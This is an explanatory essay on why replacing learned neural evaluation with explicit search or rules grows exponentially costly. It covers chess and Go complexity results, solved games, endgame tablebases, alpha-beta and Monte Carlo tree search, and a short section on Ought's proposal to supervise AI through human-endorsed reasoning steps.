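# The exponential cost of replacing learned evaluation with explicit search

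## What does it mean to replace a learned judgment with explicit steps?

Trained neural networks and experienced people often judge a case quickly without working through reasons. A chess master looks at a board and knows who stands better, and an image classifier labels a photograph in a fraction of a second. Since at least 1950, computer scientists have asked whether a procedure made of stated steps could reach the same judgments, and how many steps it would need. The obvious procedures are to search every line of play, sum over every combination of causes, or write a rule for every case. For many problems, the number of steps these procedures need grows exponentially with problem size. Theorems prove that some of this growth is unavoidable. For the rest, the evidence is that people have looked for a shorter procedure and have not found one.

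In chess, a fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break down. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a fortress where only one move, king to g7, holds the draw. A neural network named CF-240M picks that move and rates the position as drawn. Such a network takes the position as a list of numbers and passes them through a fixed series of layers to produce an answer. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value network estimates the outcome of the game.

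A search program instead reaches its verdict by listing every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. To confirm a fortress this way, it has to show that every attack fails. These lines can be long because chess lets players move their pieces back and forth for fifty moves each before either can claim a draw.

The network's judgment is an example of learned evaluation, which a trained network or an experienced person produces in one fast pass, without listing reasons. The search is an example of explicit reconstruction, which reaches the same judgment through stated steps that someone can check one at a time.

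A network's forward pass is also a series of steps, and anyone with the weights can check each multiplication, but no multiplication can be read as a statement about chess. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have every weight and every elementary operation of a Go-playing network and still cannot say how it chooses one move over another.

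The boundary between learned judgment and explicit steps is somewhat blurred, because what a network computes in a single pass can be partly translated into checkable rules. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the single pass of the chess network Leela Chess Zero into thousands of small components and wrote chess rules to match a selection of them. One component marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. Its rule held in 97.0% of the cases where the component was active, and the component was active in 86.6% of the cases that the rule covers. For a component tied to the enemy queen's threats of immediate checkmate, the figures were 67.0% and 10.0%.

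### Possible in principle

A finite game always has an explicit procedure for evaluating its positions. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the argument for chess. The game has no element of chance after the choice of colours, both players see everything, and the rules force every game to end. Every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. The procedure finds out which by working backwards from finished games. A position with White to move is won for White if at least one move leads to a position already marked as won for White. It is lost if every move leads to a position marked as won for Black, and otherwise it is a draw.

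Shannon called this result "of the nature of an existence theorem" and said that no practical method was known for sorting a general position into its category. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced the Go program AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) state the same fact for all games of perfect information. Every such game has an optimal value function that assigns the correct outcome to each position, and a program could compute it by searching the game tree, the branching diagram of all sequences of moves that can follow a position.

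The difficulty is the size of that tree. If a player has b options at each step (the branching factor) and the game lasts d steps (the depth), there are bᵈ possible sequences. Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 options and 80 steps, or roughly 10¹²³ sequences, and Go at about 250 options and 150 steps, or roughly 10³⁶⁰. Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ for chess. With some 30 legal moves on each side, a move by White and a reply by Black give about 10³ possibilities, and he assumed forty such pairs per game. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his numbers give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

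Faster hardware helps very little against this kind of growth. By Shannon's figures, a computer a thousand times faster can look ahead one more move by each side in the same time.

At small depths, though, search takes little compute and can do better than a learned judgment. Lin and colleagues examined a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. In a single pass, Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. A program that tried each legal move and looked one step ahead would find the mate within a few dozen tries.

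### How complexity theory sorts problems

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, n. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the differences it studies are so large that they amount to differences in kind, like that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Polynomial growth means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n². Exponential growth means something like 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, a method that takes n² steps finishes in ten microseconds for an input of size 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs thirteen days for an input of size 50 and about forty trillion years for one of size 100.

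Theorists call a problem feasible if a polynomial method solves it. Aaronson concedes that an exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but he defends the convention because most polynomial methods have turned out to be usable and most exponential ones have not. A second convention matters more for learned judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a method's running time by its worst case, the most steps it takes on any input of a given size. A problem can be hard in this sense even if most of the inputs people meet are easy.

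Five classes recur in the literature.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time method solves. Whether two numbers share a common factor is one of them: Euclid's method answers after a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, however hard it may be to find. A filled-in Sudoku grid is the usual example.
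- **#P** (read "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Adding up probabilities over many combinations of causes is a problem of this type.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Many two-player games of limited length belong here, because a search can follow one line at a time and reuse its memory.
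- **EXPTIME**, also written EXP, contains the problems solvable in exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class.

In the Cambridge lectures *Complexity Theory*, Dawar (2008) states that P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Counting solutions falls between NP and PSPACE in difficulty, because the count shows whether a solution exists, and a program can compute it by trying candidates one at a time in the same memory.

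Few of the gaps in this ladder have been proved. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, because a large enough increase in allowed time always lets a machine decide more problems. At least one step between them must therefore be a real increase in difficulty, but nobody has shown which. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP either, though almost all theorists assume that they differ. "NP-hard", "#P-hard" and "PSPACE-complete" therefore mean "exponential as far as anyone knows", while an EXPTIME-complete problem, such as chess generalised to boards of any size, provably has no polynomial method.

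### Compressibility

A few explicit rules can sometimes replace a judgment even when the game tree is large. Lillicrap and Kording start from tic-tac-toe. The nine squares can be filled in 362,880 different orders, but play stops once someone has three in a row, which leaves 255,168 different games. A table of positions would be shorter, with at most 19,683 entries, because each square is either empty, an X or an O. Lillicrap and Kording say that three rules, ordered by importance, are enough for unbeatable play. The exact number depends on how much one puts into each rule, but the rules would fit on an index card however they are counted.

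They call a judgment compressible to the extent that a description much shorter than the list of cases reproduces it.

Shannon's example of the matchstick game Nim is more striking because its rule is exact for any number of piles of any size. Players take turns removing matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Write the pile sizes in binary, one under the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The outer columns each contain two ones and the middle column contains one, so the player to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even and puts the opponent in a losing position. The tree of possible games grows enormously as the piles grow, but the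 rule identifies the winner without searching it.

Argument can sometimes replace search even when no general rule exists. Shannon considered a version of chess that differs only in letting players pass. In this version, White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position with the colors reversed. Since White could not force a win by moving first, neither can Black. The proof takes a few lines, but it does not show how White should play.

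Lillicrap and Kording know of no compact way to express the immediate value of a Go position. They put the number of possible games above 10 to the power 10⁴⁸, and the number of reasonably likely ones at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰. They conjecture that the rules of good Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that any short list of them leaves out rules that still carry a lot of information about how to improve. As evidence they cite the long effort to distil the game into instructional books, which they consider largely unsuccessful. That is far from proof that no short description exists. The size of the game tree doesn't prove it either, because Nim can also have a huge tree, yet a short rule is enough to play it perfectly.

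The rules of Go plus an instruction to search to the end describe perfect play in a few pages of code. The standard measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, however long that program takes to run, so perfect Go is simple by this measure. Lillicrap and Kording find that it lacks a description that is both short and quick to apply.

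### Time, length and labour

"Exponential cost" can refer to computing time (the number of steps needed to reach one judgment), the length of the written procedure, or the labour of collecting the knowledge that goes into it. Arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

A program can save time by being longer. Shannon's alternative to search was a dictionary listing the right move for every possible chess position. It needs only one lookup per move, but it must have about 10⁴³ entries. Aaronson describes the same tradeoff for conversation. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious, then a finite table could list the proper reply to every possible conversation so far, though it would not fit in the observable universe. He uses this example to show that it is not enough to claim a program is possible, and that the serious question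 is whether it must be exponentially wasteful in time, memory or length. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) says that such a table feels like cheating because it already contains all the actual computation.

Labour is easier to overlook. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts can't be derived, so someone has to collect them from the world one by one, and do the same for each of the roughly 30,000 categories of object that people know. The amount of work doesn't grow exponentially, but it is very large, and faster computers don't remove it from a project that relies on people writing the facts down.

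Learned evaluation also takes computation, most of it before the model is used. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish rates each move. Producing the 15.3 billion training ratings took Stockfish the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one processor. The network plays at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games without looking ahead, although Stockfish, which does search, remains stronger.

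| Way of judging in chess | Time | Length | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every line to the end | about 10¹²⁰ lines from the starting position | a short program | only the rules of the game |
| Dictionary of all positions | one lookup | about 10⁴³ entries | search or a chess master must supply every entry |
| Network trained by Ruoss and colleagues | one pass per legal move | 270 million numbers | 15.3 billion ratings from an engine |

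The network is small beside the dictionary and fast beside the search. What it lacks is steps that a person could read and dispute.

### Why this matters for supervising AI

That lack is why the question has moved from game programming into AI safety. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued in a 2018 presentation that developers usually train a system on its results, so they control how it reaches decisions only indirectly and do not observe it. Yet that process, Ought argued, determines whether the system is really working towards the intended task. Ought proposed to supervise the reasoning by building systems from small steps that people endorse. A bad outcome could then arise only through a chain of steps that humans had approved, which Ought considered "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point.

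The proposal depends on factored cognition, the possibility of splitting a complex task into small, meaningful pieces that different people can handle separately. In Ought's design, each person might spend fifteen minutes on one question, see only what it contains, and pass subquestions to others.

Some judgments hardly need to be replaced with explicit steps. In chess, a mate in one is easy to check, whoever found it, by playing the move and looking at the board. But a judgment that a fortress will hold can be checked only if someone can explain why every attack fails, in an explanation short enough to follow.

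Ought's own examples show both the time and the labour that explicit steps can require. In its presentation, Ought suggests a way to decide whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on anyone's feel for the language. The method computes the meaning of a sentence from all possible pairs of its sub-phrases, which Ought acknowledges is intractable. Ought accepted exponentially large trees of questions because it did not plan to run them in full. Under a scheme called iterated amplification, a trained model would learn to imitate their results. Another example is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up concepts over weeks. A crowd of people with fifteen minutes each would need something written down to replace that learning, and Ought says it is not clear how to do this.

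Ought also observed that its system of questions and subquestions can carry out any algorithm. If the system fails on a task, it will be because people working in short, separate sessions could not come up with the right procedure.

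## How hard is it to evaluate a chess or Go position exactly?

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no procedure can correctly evaluate every chess position on boards of any size in a polynomial number of steps. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Both results apply to neural networks too, but not to the fixed boards that people play on, and they do not rule out a method that is right most of the time.

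### The theorems

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force checkmate from any given arrangement of the pieces is EXPTIME-complete in a version of chess played on an n by n board. The board size must vary because the theorem describes how the problem's difficulty grows. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, each side in this version has one king, and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens increase as a fractional power of n. The proof needs no knights.

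Exponential time is enough to evaluate any position exactly on an n × n chessboard. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 2 × 13^(n²) positions, counting whose turn it is. A program can label them by working backwards from the checkmates, as in Shannon's procedure, and call whatever remains unlabelled a draw. Proving that no much faster method exists is far harder. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did it by finding a quick way to translate any instance of a problem in EXPTIME into a chess position that White wins exactly when the answer is yes.

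Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that deciding the winner from an arbitrary Go position on an n by n board is PSPACE-hard. They could not show that the problem belongs to PSPACE, because they knew of no polynomial limit on the length of a game. Robson later proved the stronger result that Go is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which only stops a player from immediately recapturing a single stone and so restoring the previous position. Longer cycles stay legal, and games can last for exponentially many moves.

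The rule against endless games therefore greatly affects the difficulty, as Bläser and Czerner explain in their review of the known results in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026). In the table below, EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. It contains EXPTIME.

| Rule about long games | Checkers | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | no such rule |
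| Long cycles allowed | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No position may ever recur | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | unknown |

The first chess entry is James Storer's 1983 theorem. When games must end after polynomially many moves, a search needs only polynomial memory, so the problem drops to PSPACE. A ban on all repetition also makes games finite, but it makes them harder to evaluate because the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game. The Chinese rules of Go include such a ban, and after more than forty years nobody knows exactly how hard that version is. Bläser and Czerner proved it EXPSPACE-complete when the input also includes a small circuit that computes whether a given position has already occurred.

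Tournament chess has a fifty-move rule, so Storer's version, which limits the number of moves, models the real game more closely. Evaluating positions exactly in that version is believed to take exponential time, but this has been proved only for chess without a move limit.

### Building a formula out of stones and pieces

Mathematicians show that a game is hard by constructing positions in which correct play requires solving a problem already known to be hard. Lichtenstein and Sipser began with a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The first player wins if the finished formula is true, and the second wins if it is false. Deciding which player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

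They turned the formula into a game called geography, in which players take turns moving a marker along the arrows of a diagram. Nobody may revisit a point, and a player who cannot move loses. Each variable becomes a diamond with two sides, and the player who sets that variable chooses which side the marker takes. After the last diamond, the second player picks a clause, which is one of the conditions that must all hold for the formula to be true. The first player then picks a variable from that clause, and arrows lead back to the variable's diamond. If the value chosen earlier satisfies the clause, the second player's only arrow leads to a point already visited, so the first player wins. Otherwise, the second player can move once more, and the first player is then stuck.

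The next step was to build the diagram on a Go board. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Lichtenstein and Sipser constructed a position with a White group so large that its survival decides the game. Black stones surround it except at one narrow gap, which opens into corridors laid out like the geography diagram. White can save the group only by extending it through the corridors to connect with a group that has two eyes.

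Both players have to follow the route or lose within a few moves. At a junction where White has the choice, White must immediately head into one of the two corridors, or Black wins in two moves. Black must then reply on the matching point, or White captures three stones and escapes. When play returns to a variable's junction, Black wins if play passed through there earlier, and otherwise White wins. Black can therefore win the Go game exactly when the first player can make the formula true. Arrows cannot cross on a flat board, so the proof replaces each crossing with a small patch of diagram that leaves the winner unchanged.

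Each variable in that formula is set only once, so the imitated game is short and the construction proves only PSPACE-hardness. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein needed a longer game for chess, so they used one from Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra. In that game, each player controls some of the variables and changes the value of one on every turn. Each player also has a formula and loses when it becomes true. The m variables have 2ᵐ possible settings, and play can pass through exponentially many of them before anyone wins.

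*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the translation. Each variable becomes a cluster of chess pieces, and moving a rook in it switches the variable. Once the second player's losing formula is true, White's queens can leave the clusters through the exits that match the variables' current settings, and White wins. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) notes that Black can hold a draw by repeating positions if White cannot bring this about.

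The chess bound follows from the time hierarchy theorem and needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. The proof uses a program D that takes another program's text as input, runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. D finishes in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can match D on every input, because once its text is padded with enough blank lines, the program finishes within 2ⁿ steps and D's answer differs. D's problem is therefore in EXPTIME but not in P. Each input to D can be translated into a chess position, so a polynomial method for n by n chess would solve D's problem too, and no such method exists. The same reasoning shows that the hardest positions take at least 2^(nᶜ) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

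### Fixed boards, contrived positions and large trees

The theorems give no lower bound for an 8 by 8 board. Chess has a finite number of positions at that size, so a table like Shannon's dictionary would settle all of them. Lichtenstein and Sipser made the same point about the 19 by 19 Go board, where "a large table containing a winning strategy" could in principle exist, and they generalised the board to rule out that solution.

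The hard positions are also peculiar. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's admission that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from any reasonable start. Deciding who wins from the opening position could be much easier. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) gives Hex as an example. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, yet a short argument shows that the first player wins from the empty board. Like Shannon's argument about chess with passing, it does not show how to play.

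A game with a large tree can still be easy to solve. Fraenkel (2006) used Nim to refute authoritative sources that blame the difficulty of chess on its number of possible moves. A Nim game of moderate size has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. Fraenkel's 1996 paper gives a formula for the number of positions with k piles of at most n matches. It is the number of ways to choose n things from k + n, which for k = n grows about as fast as 4ⁿ. Seventy-five piles of at most seventy-five matches allow about 10⁴⁴ positions, more than Shannon's 10⁴³ for chess, but the binary rule for Nim finds the winner by checking seven columns of digits.

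Fraenkel thinks it rather unlikely that chess has an easy strategy everyone has missed, and a main reason he cites is that n by n chess is EXPTIME-complete. This is a sensible reason but not a proof for the ordinary board, because a simple rule for 8 by 8 chess could exist if it did not extend to larger boards.

Short games can also be hard to play. In one of Fraenkel's examples, the first player names a composite number x₁, and the players then take turns naming positive whole numbers x₂, x₃ and x₄. The second player wins if x₁ = (x₂ + 1)(x₄ + 1). The game is easy to evaluate, because every composite number has such factors and the second player can therefore always win. But to win, the second player must factor x₁, and RSA encryption relies on this being hard when x₁ is the product of two large primes.

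### Neural networks

The proof applies to any procedure, regardless of how it works internally. Suppose a network's size grew polynomially with the board, a polynomial-time algorithm set its weights, and the network evaluated every position correctly. Setting the weights and running one forward pass would then be a polynomial-time procedure for n by n chess, which the theorem rules out. This holds even if the algorithm is a training run and the network gives no reasons for its verdicts.

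This exclusion has a gap, because a developer could train a separate network for each board size, spend any amount of time on each, and require only that the finished network be small. Problems that allow this form the class P/poly. For each input size, they have a circuit of polynomial size that gives the right answers, whether or not anyone can find it quickly. Every fast procedure yields small circuits, by a standard theorem that Bläser and Czerner use, which converts a computation of t steps into a circuit whose size is polynomial in t. The converse does not hold in general, so the lack of a fast procedure for chess does not prove that small networks don't exist. That would follow if EXPTIME were not contained in P/poly. Theorists believe that it is not, but nobody has proved it. Polynomial-time training that uses random numbers has not been ruled out either, since nobody has proved that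 randomness cannot help this much.

Suppose small exact networks existed for every board size and could also give the number of moves until mate. Producing the network would then be enough to prove that White wins, because a sceptic could expose a faulty one by pointing to a single position where its answer conflicts with its answers one move later. For example, a position might be labelled mate in forty when no move from it leads to a mate in thirty-nine. Every problem in EXPTIME would then reduce to asking whether some network exists that no position can expose. Problems of that form are just one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Few theorists expect all of EXPTIME to fit there, so they doubt that such networks exist.

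The theorem does not rule out any network for the 8 by 8 board, even one that evaluates every position exactly. Shannon's dictionary could serve as such a network. A far smaller one may exist, but nobody knows how small it could be.

The theorem does not apply to the value networks in use, because they make mistakes. It covers procedures that are correct on every position, including contrived ones full of corridors and switches. A network trained on positions from real games needs to be accurate only on similar positions, and its errors affect the result only when the opponent can exploit them.

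### What exact solutions have cost

To weakly solve a game is to find its value from the starting position and a strategy that secures that value. To strongly solve it is to find the value of every position. A weak solution can skip most of the game tree because the proof needs only one good move at each of the proving side's turns, though it must answer every move by the opponent.

Connect Four is small enough for a strong solution on a desktop machine. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a 47-hour run that used 128 GB of memory and produced an 89.6 GB table listing each position as a win, draw or loss. A search that uses the table takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins in 41 moves, counting both sides, by starting in the centre, compared with 128 seconds without it. To let a program answer almost instantly, the author also calculated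 the value of all 184,275 positions that can arise after eight moves, which took over five hours on sixteen processor cores.

Checkers, which has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, took far longer to solve. In 2007, after about eighteen years of computing, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a weak solution, showing that the game is a draw with correct play. Exact tables were useful even before then. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), much of the strength of Chinook, the world champion checkers program, came from a database of endings with eight pieces.

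*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution of a much larger game, with about 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible game records, and the result is again a draw. Takizawa publishes one optimal game and states that if a player departs from it at any point, the software can take the other side and be certain of at least a draw.

Go has so far been solved only on very small boards. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved boards of up to 30 points under a rule that bans repeating any earlier board position. The standard board has 361 points. Their program solves the 5 by 5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best program needed 5.25 hours with six processes.

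The ban on repetition makes solving harder in practice as well as in theory. A solver normally stores the result for each position and reuses it whenever play reaches that position by another route. Under the ban, a capture can be legal on one route and illegal on another, so the stored result may be wrong. An older solver took 3.3 seconds for the 4 by 4 board under the basic ko rule and 1.1 hours under a form of the ban. Kharma and Schintke avoided most of this slowdown by proving when reuse is safe. The main condition is that the new route has not already passed through any position the winner has to create. Reuse under their conditions cut the search by a factor of about 6,000. The ban can also change the answer. On a 4 by 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under basic ko and only 12 under the ban.

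Chess positions have been evaluated exactly only near the end of the game. A program works backwards from checkmate to compute the value of every position with a given set of pieces, and stores the values in an endgame tablebase. Counting the kings, there are 5 possible sets of three pieces, 110 of five, 1,001 of seven and 2,520 of eight. The number of positions grows much faster, by a factor of about 90 from seven pieces to eight.

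| Pieces on the board | Legal positions | Storage | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 16 TB | complete and public |
| 8, with two pawns facing each other on a file | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 63 TiB | public since February 2026 |
| 8, all positions | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) | a few sets of pieces |

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the seven-piece set, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Readers commenting on the post put the exact count at 423,836,835,667,331 positions and the storage at about 0.3 bits each, which gives the 16 terabytes in the table.

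Lichess' *Op1* describes the partial eight-piece set, in which every position has a white pawn and a black pawn blocking each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there has been a capture, so the programmers could leave out most of the promotions that make the full set so laborious. The partial set covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practical games. Lichess says full eight-piece tables "are not on the horizon".

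In May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, De Man reported a program that can build the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. It took 5 hours and 40 minutes to build the table for four knights against two rooks. He guessed that each of the largest sets without pawns would take 12.5 days and the largest with one pawn about a month. At first he did not expect the whole collection before the end of 2030, and he called hosting two petabytes of data the real problem. Another programmer later wrote in the thread that he could afford to host two to three petabytes. A table for the full game would be far larger, since Shannon's estimate of 10⁴³ positions is more than 10²⁶ times the number in the eight-piece set.

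Exact tables have corrected some old expert judgments. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, recounts that chess writers since Salvio in 1634 had considered queen against two bishops a general draw, until Kenneth Thompson's computer analysis in the 1980s found a win that takes 71 moves. Stiller's own program found a win of 243 moves in a six-piece ending. Despite close study by grandmasters, it took about thirty years to establish that moving the bishop to h1 was the only way to draw an ending from the ninth game of the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov. The new tables give the same answer in a lookup.

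These corrections help a strong engine surprisingly little. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a participant reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, only one of which could consult tables for positions with up to six pieces. That copy finished 1.26 Elo points ahead, on a scale where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1. The margin of error was 1.46 points, so the true gain may be zero.

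## How much search does a better evaluation save a game-playing program?

A strong chess program stops its search long before the game ends and estimates who is winning in the positions it has reached. With a better estimate, it can search fewer moves ahead and play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in the board game Hex. Using ten times more computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. Training takes a lot of computation, though, and the strongest game-playing networks learn largely from the results of search.

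### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The basic method is depth-limited minimax. The program lists every sequence of moves up to a chosen depth and applies an evaluation function to each final position. This function returns a number that is high when White stands better. The program then works backwards, on the assumption that White picks the move with the highest value and Black the move with the lowest. If E(s) is the evaluation of position s, and V(s, d) is its value with d steps of search left, then:

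- V(s, 0) = E(s)
- V(s, d) = the maximum of V(s′, d − 1) if White is to move, and the minimum if Black is,

where s′ runs over the positions one move after s. If d is large enough to reach the end of every game, this is Shannon's exact procedure. For shallower searches, Shannon proposed an evaluation that mainly counts material, with a queen worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop or knight three.

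At 35 moves per position, a search of eight steps covers 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while examining fewer lines. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves White slightly ahead. It then searches move B, and the first reply it checks wins a knight for Black. Black can do at least that well against B, so White will prefer A, and the program can drop B without checking the other 34 replies.

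The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. To prove that White can get at least a certain value, the program must search one good move at each of White's four turns and every reply at each of Black's four, which is 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines. Proving that White can get no more takes another 1.5 million, with the roles reversed. The two proofs share one line, so a search that always tries the best move first needs 3,001,249 lines, about 750,000 times fewer than the full count.

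Perfect ordering would require knowing the best move before the search begins. Engines guess it from quick evaluations and shallower searches, so their work falls between the two extremes. Even with perfect ordering, the work grows exponentially, with every two extra steps of depth multiplying it by 35 instead of 1,225. An evaluation good enough to replace two steps of lookahead therefore reduces the work by a factor of at least 35.

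Even a very large search can fail to correct an evaluation error. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports that Stockfish examined 11 billion positions from the fortress that CF-240M rated as drawn, and still gave the attacking side a score of +7. The score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. With perfect move ordering and no other shortcuts, a search of 11 billion positions would reach a depth of about twelve steps. Stockfish looks much deeper because it also skips unpromising moves, but a draw under the fifty-move rule requires a hundred steps without a capture or pawn move. The developers of Stockfish 18, a later version, say it evaluates fortresses significantly better.

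### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on the moves that have looked best so far. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, where a single network produces both the policy and the value. Each simulation adds one position to the tree:

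1. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions explored so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
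3. It raises N by one for every move on the path and updates each Q with the new value.

The bonus makes the program try likely moves first without permanently ignoring the others. A move with a policy probability of 60% needs eleven visits before its bonus falls to that of an unvisited move with 5%, since 0.60 / 12 = 0.05. After that, the search depends increasingly on the averages. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it visited most.

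AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At 250 moves per position, looking at every reply to every move would take 62,500. Even so, search made the program much stronger. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the policy's first choice without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

The network without search was also only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 with weaker networks and a search running on 176 graphics processors. A better evaluation had replaced nearly all of that search, but the network had learned its evaluation from search. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, searching before every move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of each game.

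### Fast and slow evaluation in chess

Early chess programs combined fast search with hand-written evaluation rules. Ruoss and colleagues describe systems like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as the culmination of this approach. Stockfish also started out this way, but in 2020 its developers added a neural network to Stockfish 12 that was small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The idea came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Version 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost, though some of that gain came from retuning the rest of the engine.

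Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written rules altogether in 2024. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists under 5 September 2026, evaluates positions with a single network. Its developers trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong network from the Leela project. Stockfish still uses the network's evaluations in an alpha-beta search.

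Engines like Stockfish evaluate a huge number of positions, using very little computation on each. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 per second. The ratio is about 125,000, but it is only a rough guide to how much more computation a large network uses per position, because the games and machines differ.

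Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's training to chess and shogi. Stockfish usually beats Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists a Stockfish cup victory in January 2026 with seven wins, twelve draws and three losses, and Leela as runner-up.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that shows how much search adds to each kind of network. A policy player makes one pass through its network and plays the move with the highest probability. A value player evaluates the position after every legal move, which takes about thirty passes, and plays the best one.

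| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2935 (1.5 seconds per position) |

Leela's value network without search finished 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations. It needed about a thirteenth as many evaluations for nearly the same strength, although each one may have taken more computation. Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons are approximate because the programs differ in their training and in what they receive as input about the game's history.

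New versions of a program often improve evaluation and search together. The developers of Stockfish 17 said that someone upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. Unlike Jones's experiment, their comparison did not separate the contribution of evaluation from that of search.

### An exchange rate between training and search

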